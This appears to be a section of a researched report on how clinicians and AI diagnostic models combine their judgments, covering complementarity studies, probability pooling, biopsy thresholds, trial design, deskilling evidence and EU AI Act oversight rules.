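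Their own study used conversations instead of written cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, covering 40 deliberately difficult cases. In a random subset of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and suggestions for the physical examination. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

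| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the three | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Right diagnosis first | 47.8% | 57.0% (not significant) |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 38.8% | 55.8% (not significant) |

The first row was the study's main result, and it was significant. It is also the measure that a list of suggestions can most easily improve, since a doctor can keep her own diagnosis and fill the two remaining places from the list. The second row is closer to a real decision about what to treat.

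The study in the last row improves on the studies of automation bias in the previous section because the assistant also ran, hidden from the doctors, during the consultations without support. Doctors arrived at the assistant's wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time when they could see its output and 38.8% of the time when they couldn't. Looking only at assisted doctors would have made all of the 55.8% look like over-reliance, when the estimated effect of seeing the suggestion was 17 percentage points. That estimate is itself uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.89 to 5.19, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

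The high rate of shared mistakes may have arisen because the assistant's only input was the conversation, which the doctor had also heard. If the doctor didn't ask about a symptom, both lacked that information. The assistant's suggested questions could reduce this problem by bringing out new evidence, which a model that only reads a finished case can't do.

The gain of 12 points may be larger than a real practice would see, because family doctors can normally look things up and the study didn't allow this in either condition. The study also lists the company that makes the assistant as an affiliation. The main comparison doesn't include the assistant working alone, but independent doctors graded its suggestions in every consultation and the data are public, so other researchers could calculate how often it was right and test for complementarity.

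### Seven studies in which clinicians judged first

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical datasets that record, for every case, the clinician's initial diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis, and the clinician's final diagnosis after seeing the AI's. Most trials don't record all of these. In three of the seven datasets, the final diagnoses were right more often than both the clinicians' initial diagnoses and the AI's.

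Campagner and colleagues derive the conditions for this by counting disagreements. If clinicians never change a diagnosis when the AI agrees with it, the final diagnosis differs from the AI's only when a clinician overrides the AI. As in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the final diagnoses are more accurate than the AI's only if more than half of these overrides are right. They call this condition Human Correction.

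Likewise, the final diagnoses are more accurate than the clinician's first ones if her switches to the AI's diagnosis correct more errors than they introduce, a condition called Algorithmic Correction. Complementarity requires both this condition and Human Correction. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, only Human Correction needs checking, because final diagnoses that beat the AI's on average must also beat the clinician's. Algorithmic Correction is the one to check if the clinician is more accurate.

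Clinicians sometimes change a diagnosis even when the AI agrees with it. The full condition therefore adds these changes to both comparisons. The table gives the counts for two of the datasets.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the AI, rightly | 202 | 954 |
| Overrode the AI, wrongly | 238 | 251 |
| Adopted the AI's diagnosis, rightly | 46 | 827 |
| Adopted the AI's diagnosis, wrongly | 21 | 540 |
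| Corrected a diagnosis that both had wrong | 1 | 245 |
| Abandoned a diagnosis that both had right | 11 | 173 |

For the knee scans, the AI helped the radiologists a little, but they would have done better to follow it every time. They got 1,196 answers right out of 1,548, 46 fewer than the AI's 1,242. They lost 238 − 202 = 36 right answers by overriding the AI, and another 11 − 1 = 10 by changing diagnoses on which they and the AI had agreed. Compared with their own first diagnoses, they gained 46 − 21 = 25 right answers by adopting the AI's and lost the same 10, for a net gain of 15.

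In the endoscopy study, the doctors' final diagnoses were right in 80.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for their first diagnoses and 72.9% for the AI. They got 775 more cases right than the AI did, with a net gain of 703 (954 − 251) from overriding it and 72 (245 − 173) from changing diagnoses on which they and the AI had agreed. They got 359 more right than in their first diagnoses, with a net gain of 287 (827 − 540) in cases where they had first disagreed with the AI and the same 72 where they had agreed.

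The next table shows all seven datasets, with percentages calculated from the published counts. In the last column, an override is right if the AI was wrong.

| Dataset | Clinicians first | AI | Final | Right overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 of 440 |
| Electrocardiograms | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 of 173 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 of 1,059 |
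| Endoscopy, inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 of 686 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 of 839 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 of 54 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 of 1,205 |

In the first four datasets, the AI alone did better than the clinicians alone, and fewer than half of the clinicians' overrides were right. In the other three, the clinicians alone did slightly better, and most of their overrides were right. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven datasets, so the AI improved on the clinicians' first diagnoses in each one.

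In the four failures, clinicians overrode the AI too often. They stuck to their first diagnosis in 68% to 87% of disagreements. When the radiologists reading knee scans had the wrong diagnosis and the AI had the right one, they kept their own in 238 of 284 cases. Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures differently, as a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. But if the clinicians had been more willing to correct the AI without becoming better at telling when it was wrong, they would have done worse.

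This stubbornness does more harm when the AI is stronger. In the study of bleeding risk, the AI was right in 68% of disagreements, so keeping one's own diagnosis by default was usually a mistake. The doctors who assessed ulcerative colitis were no less stubborn than most of those in the failed studies. They adopted the AI's correct diagnosis in only 174 of the 519 cases in which their own was wrong. Their final diagnoses were still more accurate than both the AI's and their own initial ones, largely because they were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

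Another weakness of the design is that every clinician looked at each case twice, and none of the datasets has a control group that looked again without AI. Such a group might have improved too. In the ulcerative colitis study, the final diagnoses included 70 more right answers than the first ones. Changes to diagnoses on which the clinician and the AI had agreed accounted for a net 37 of these. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that repeats the clinician's wrong answer gives her no reason to switch to the right one, so a second look at the images probably produced many of those corrections.

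Some of the counts also don't match the numbers of readers and cases. Twelve radiologists reading 120 knee scans should produce 1,440 diagnoses, but the table lists 1,548. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays should produce 84, but the table lists 288. The electrocardiogram study has twice the expected 420, and the colorectal study is short by four. The paper doesn't explain these differences. The X-ray study showed by far the largest gain, but its count is more than three times the expected number, so it is the least reliable of the three successes.

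Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. Such studies can show how clinicians respond to advice, but the researchers chose the advice and how often it was wrong. The two studies with real AI systems, on X-rays and colorectal lesions, both showed complementarity. Two studies are too few to conclude that real systems work better than simulated ones, especially since the clinicians outperformed the AI in both.

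### What separates success from failure

The relative accuracy of the clinician and the model explains much of the pattern. Combinations did best where the clinician was about as accurate as the model or slightly more accurate, as in three of the seven datasets, and worst where the model was much more accurate, as with GPT-4. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same in their meta-analyses. This implies that assistance will work less well as models improve, unless clinicians get better at recognizing the few cases in which they have information the model lacks.

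How disagreements between physicians and models are settled also seems to matter. On written cases, Zöller and colleagues' fixed formula outperformed both physicians and models, whereas physicians who could consult GPT-4 and weigh its advice themselves scored far below GPT-4 alone. The comparison is rough because the studies used different cases and scoring, but the pattern is consistent with the weighting errors that Agarwal and colleagues measured in radiologists.

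Breast screening avoids some of those errors because a disagreement leads to further review instead of a quick choice. In ScreenTrustCAD, a radiologist who saw nothing suspicious couldn't overrule the AI on her own. Two radiologists discussed the mammogram, and if they still had doubts, they called the woman back for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Those tests supply evidence that neither the radiologist nor the AI had at first, whereas the physicians in the GPT-4 trial had to settle each disagreement from the same written case.

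This approach works only where more tests are available and fairly safe. It also takes time. In Lehnen's study, using the AI as a third reader raised the number of mammograms sent for discussion from 1,403 to 2,264 and found 10 more cancers.

Whether a trial needs a model-only group depends on whether the model can do the job by itself. Sánchez describes two trials of software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Unlike a model that reads mammograms, this software can't do the job by itself, so it is enough to show that doctors do better with it than without it.

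### From accuracy to patients' health

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it improves her treatment. The vignette studies can't show whether it does, because their cases have known answers and nobody is treated. Participants also receive the relevant facts in a tidy form or, in Cusacovich's study, can request them from a language model, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it misleadingly.

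*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports the language-model trial with the most realistic setting. It randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot mainly saved time. Consultations were 29% shorter with it, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4, and patients found it easier to communicate with their doctors. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the chatbot's report, and their notes hardly differed between the groups. The trial's main outcomes were time, coordination and communication, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot improved patients' health.

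Screening trials measure something closer to health outcomes, but finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, detection rose by 1.0 cancer per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always spread. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, wasn't statistically significant. The gain in detection during colonoscopy was also concentrated in small adenomas, and neither colonoscopy trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer.

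The Swedish trial is more encouraging on this point, since sensitivity rose with AI support for invasive cancers but not for those in situ. Fewer interval cancers were large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). However, these are descriptive counts, and the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had unnecessary treatment. The 175 interval cancers among its 106,000 women were too few to settle whether AI support lowers their number. Deaths from breast cancer are rarer still in the first years after screening, so a trial of AI's effect on mortality would need many more women or a much longer follow-up, by the end of which hospitals would probably have replaced the model tested.

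## Acting on the combined probability and checking it in use

The clinic set its 10% biopsy threshold by weighing the harm of a needless biopsy against the harm of a missed disease. It can use the same weighting to judge whether combining the overseer's and the model's probabilities is worthwhile.

### Where the threshold comes from

Count the harm of a needless biopsy as 1 and the harm of a missed disease as 9. If a patient's probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected harm of 1 − p, and sending the patient home has an expected harm of 9p. The two are equal when p is 10%, so the clinic should perform a biopsy above that. In general,

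action threshold = harm of a needless action / (harm of a needless action + harm of a missed case).

The odds at the threshold, 1 to 9, are the ratio of the two harms. A clinic that finds the harms hard to state can therefore choose a threshold first and infer the ratio from it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would choose a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

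In the running case, where the threshold for a biopsy is 10%, the linear pool of 16% leads to a biopsy and the logarithmic pool of 8.6% doesn't. They differ because the linear pool averages probabilities and the logarithmic pool averages log odds. The model's 30% is 20 percentage points above the threshold and the clinician's 2% is only 8 below it, so the average probability is above the threshold. In log odds, the model is 1.35 above and the clinician 1.69 below, so the average is below. Both pools would lead to the same decision if a missed disease were less than about 5 times or more than about 11 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

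Sending the patient home by mistake adds more expected harm than performing a biopsy by mistake. If the true risk is 16%, sending her home has an expected harm of 1.44, compared with 0.84 for a biopsy, a difference of 0.60. If the true risk is 8.6%, a biopsy has an expected harm of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for sending her home, a difference of only 0.14. A clinic with no idea which pool is right should therefore perform the biopsy.

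*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a threshold based on costs requires calibrated probabilities. The pooled figure is usually underconfident, so the clinic should recalibrate it before comparing it with the 10% threshold.

### Acting if either source flags, or only if both do

Many organisations act if either source raises an alarm, or only if both do, instead of pooling the probabilities. To compare these rules with pooling, suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are ill and that the clinician and the model are equally good. With a threshold of 10%, each flags 80% of ill patients and 7% of healthy ones. The table shows the results when their errors are independent and when their log odds have a correlation of 0.5 among ill patients and among healthy ones. Harm is the number of false alarms plus nine times the number of missed cases. The figures for pooling assume that the log odds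 follow bell curves, as in the earlier idealized case, and that the clinic has fitted the right weights.

| Rule | Missed (independent) | False alarms (independent) | Harm (independent) | Missed (correlated) | False alarms (correlated) | Harm (correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 100 | 665 | 1,565 | 100 | 665 | 1,565 |
| Either flags | 20 | 1,283 | 1,463 | 44 | 1,144 | 1,540 |
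| Both flag | 180 | 47 | 1,667 | 156 | 186 | 1,590 |
| Best pool | 40 | 294 | 654 | 72 | 503 | 1,151 |

If the errors are independent, both sources miss 4% of the ill patients (20% of 20%), or 20 people. With correlated errors they both miss 44, because a patient who looks healthy to one source is more likely to look healthy to the other. Correlation makes both simple rules more like using one source alone.

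Pooling does much better in both cases because it takes into account how sure each source is. Under the either-flags rule, a patient has a biopsy if one source gives 11%, even if the other gives 0.1%. The rule also sends home patients like the one in the earlier example, for whom both sources gave 8%. Even a logarithmic pool without fitted weights would have a harm of about 700 with independent errors and 1,170 with correlated ones.

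If only yes-or-no flags are available, the clinic can choose between the either-flags and both-flags rules by looking at past patients whom exactly one source flagged. If the two sources' errors are independent, 160 of these 1,396 patients are ill. That is 11.5%, slightly above the 10% threshold, so the either-flags rule is slightly better. Below 10%, the both-flags rule would be better. When a missed case is far worse than a false alarm, the either-flags rule is usually better. In the earlier example of an AI agent's plan that could cause $1 million of damage and costs $1,000 to stop, the threshold is 0.1%, and the share of disputed plans that are unsafe is probably higher.

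### What to do about a large disagreement

A large disagreement deserves a closer look only if it leaves the decision in doubt. If the clinician's probability is 40% and the model's is 95%, the patient needs a biopsy either way. If the probabilities are 2% and 30%, they fall on opposite sides of the biopsy threshold, so the disagreement is worth examining.

The clinic should first check that both sources assessed the right patient, the right scan and the same question, because this is the easiest check. It can then ask a second clinician for her own probability, which she should give before seeing either figure. A test that provides new evidence is usually more useful than another reading of the same scan.

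A clinic can calculate whether a test is worth the delay. Suppose it believes the two sources' evidence is independent, so the patient's combined probability is 14%. An immediate biopsy has an expected harm of 0.86. Suppose also that a blood test detects 90% of ill patients and clears 80% of healthy ones, and that the clinic would perform a biopsy only after a positive result. The expected harm is then 0.14 × 0.10 × 9 = 0.13 from missed disease plus 0.86 × 0.20 = 0.17 from needless biopsies, or 0.30. The test therefore reduces expected harm by 0.56, before counting its own cost and the delay.

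If the test itself counts as 0.10, that leaves 0.46 for the harm from delay. Delay mainly harms patients who are ill, 14% of the total, so waiting is worthwhile if it harms an ill patient by less than 0.46/0.14, or about 3.3. That is a little over a third of the harm of missing the disease. Waiting would easily meet this condition for a slow-growing tumour but not for a suspected stroke.

The same test would be useless for a patient with a combined probability of 60%. A negative result would lower her probability only to 16%, so she would still have a biopsy, but later. For an AI agent's plan, waiting often does little harm, so pausing is justified even if a second look has only a modest chance of changing the decision. An exception is a plan to stop a cyberattack already under way.

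The clinic should record how each disagreement turned out. If the second look nearly always supports the same source, the pool is giving that source too little weight.

### Extreme probabilities and overrides

The section on pooling suggested a floor on the probability each source can report. A rule of thumb helps set it. If none of n past cases with very low figures turned out positive, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. If the model gave 1,000 patients a probability below 0.1% and none were ill, the floor should be about 0.3%. A company with an action threshold of 0.1% would need to see about 3,000 plans that its monitor rated almost certainly safe all prove safe before it could run such plans on the monitor's rating alone.

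High probabilities need a separate cap because a clinic sees far fewer of them than low ones. If the model rated only 100 patients almost certain to be ill, and all of them were ill, the cap should be about 97%. The clinic should apply both limits after recalibrating each source and before pooling them.

Even with a floor, one source can outweigh the other. If the clinician gives 30% and the model gives its floor of 0.3%, the logarithmic pool is 3.5% and the patient goes home. The clinician still needs a way to override the pool when she knows a decisive fact, such as that the scan was mislabelled.

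The overseer should enter the fact that justifies each override. The software should store that fact with her original probability, the model's output and version number, the pooled probability, the decision and the outcome. Without this record, nobody can answer Meehl's question of how often clinicians are right when they claim special knowledge.

Campagner and colleagues' condition that more than half of the overrides must be right assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. The clinic's mistakes aren't, so the standard depends on whether clinicians are cancelling biopsies or adding them. Cancelling biopsies that the pool recommended does more good than harm if fewer than 10% of those patients are ill, while adding biopsies that it didn't recommend does so if more than 10% are. The clinic might reasonably let any clinician add a biopsy alone but require a colleague's agreement to cancel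 one. Similarly, an engineer could stop an AI agent's plan alone but would need a second signature to run a plan that the pool had blocked.

### Testing the combination on live cases

Before the test begins, the clinic should fix the weights and the threshold, and name the source it expects to be better alone. Picking that source after seeing the results would overstate its performance. If the clinic can't tell which source is better, it can require the combination to beat each of them in a separate significance test. The clinic doesn't need to correct for making two comparisons, because the combination has to pass both tests.

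The clinician's logged first estimate, the model's output and the pooled probability should all cover the same patients. The clinic then needs to follow up the patients it sent home, as the section on fitting describes.

It should score decisions as well as accuracy. The usual measure of the value of decisions is net benefit, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines as

net benefit = (true positives / patients) − (false positives / patients) × (odds at the threshold).

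At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1/9, so the harm of nine needless biopsies equals the benefit of one detected case. The next table applies this weighting to the example with independent errors.

| Rule | Accuracy | Net benefit per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 95.0% | 0 |
| One source alone | 92.4% | 326 |
| Either flags | 87.0% | 337 |
| Both flag | 97.7% | 315 |
| Best pool | 96.7% | 427 |

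The both-flags rule has the highest accuracy, and performing no biopsies is more accurate than using either source. But the pool clearly has the highest net benefit, and the both-flags rule has a lower net benefit than one source alone. Using the pool instead of one source is equivalent to detecting about 100 more cases per 10,000 patients. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) recommends also comparing any model with treating everyone and treating no one, since neither requires a prediction. Performing a biopsy on everyone here has a net benefit of −556.

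The Brier score can mislead too. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that it amounts to an average of a rescaled net benefit over all thresholds, most of which no clinic would use. The paper suggests averaging only over the relevant range, such as 5% to 20%. That would suit a clinic that is unsure whether a missed disease is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

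The clinic should also report results by age, sex, scanner and clinician, because a pool can do better overall while missing more cases in a small group.

### How many cases the test needs

If two methods judge the same cases, only the cases in which exactly one of them is right say anything about which is better. Suppose the combination is right and the model wrong in 6% of cases, and the reverse happens in 4%. The gain in accuracy is 2 percentage points, and the methods differ in 10% of cases. For an 80% chance of detecting such a gain at the usual 5% significance level,

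cases needed ≈ 7.85 × (share of cases in which exactly one is right) / (gain)².

This is 7.85 × 0.10/0.02², or about 1,960 cases. If the split were 3% and 1%, the gain would be the same but 785 cases would be enough. If it were 11% and 9%, the test would need about 3,900.

Testing the two methods on separate groups of patients requires many more patients than testing both on the same group. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 88% to 90% would take about 7,700 patients, half in each group.

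A paired test can detect even smaller gains if the methods rarely differ. In the fact-checking study, routing and the model alone could differ only on the 280 sentences that went to people. Jain and colleagues found routing's gain of 1.6 points statistically significant (p = 0.012, which doesn't account for how they chose the threshold).

For a rare disease, the clinic may care more about sensitivity than overall accuracy. Only ill patients count towards sensitivity, so detecting a 2-point gain with 10% disagreement would take 1,960 ill patients, or about 39,000 patients in total at a base rate of 5%. A single clinic is unlikely to see that many in a reasonable time and may have to share data with others. It will have even less data on subgroups, so it should report subgroup results with a margin of error instead of claiming that the pool works equally well for everyone.

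### Changes in the model and the patients

A combination that passes its test can still get worse later. Byun and Wilder list constant changes to models among the reasons people can't be sure how good a model's predictions are. When a vendor releases an update, the clinic can run the new version in the background on the same patients as the old one until it has enough cases to refit the weights.

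Changes in the patients are harder to notice because nobody announces them. The clinic can look for them by regularly repeating the earlier comparison of predicted and observed disease rates. If the pooled probabilities of 1,000 patients add up to 50, the clinic should expect about 50 cases, with a standard deviation of at most 7. If 70 are ill, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the clinic should correct for the new base rate or refit the rule.

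Since the clinic waits up to 12 months for outcomes, it also needs earlier warnings. Every month, it can track each source's average probability and the average gap between them. A sudden rise in the model's average suggests a change in the patients or the equipment. A shrinking gap may mean that the clinician has started looking at the model's output before entering her own estimate.

### Changes in the clinician's skill

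A clinician who works with a model every day may become worse at judging without it. The combined probability depends on her unaided estimate, so the weight originally given to that estimate would then be too high.

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths. The software was switched on or off by date, so some colonoscopies were still done without it. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment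 for patients' age and sex.

The study wasn't randomized, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors were rushing. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

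Detection with AI was 25.3% in the second period, also below the earlier 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may do well in trials partly because the doctors in the control groups have lost skill. But a change in patients or working conditions could also explain why detection was lower both with and without AI.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply printed alongside the letter, the Polish team described its study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

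A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
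| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial was less sensitive than planned. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The standard formula gives about 1,380. For the experienced doctors, the unadjusted figures are compatible with anything from a 5-point drop to a 3-point rise.

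The two studies also measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. That would do little to help a clinic that pools, because it needs good unaided estimates while the model is in daily use. The Polish study is closer to that situation, despite its weaker design. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is closer still and found no decline in unaided detection, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring. But over three years, doctors' ordinary improvement could hide a loss caused by the AI.

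A clinic that records a clinician's estimate before showing her the model's can check whether her estimates are getting worse, at no extra risk to patients. It should compare her Brier score on recent patients with her earlier one, after checking that the mix of patients hasn't changed. If her estimates are getting worse, the clinic should find out why and give them less weight in the combined probability.

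### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any situation. It must also enable them to stay aware that they may tend towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, the Act imposes a stricter form of the both-flags rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

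These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Council of the EU, 2026; European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that most AI-enabled medical devices are in the second group, so the 2028 date would probably apply to the clinic's model. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

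Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, a much weaker standard than evidence that overseers weigh the model correctly. The trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training suggested that people who know about the problem can still follow wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the setting where it is used cause the bias.

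Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the system works, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page explains. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The clinic should keep them longer, because it won't know for up to 12 months whether a patient it sent home was ill.
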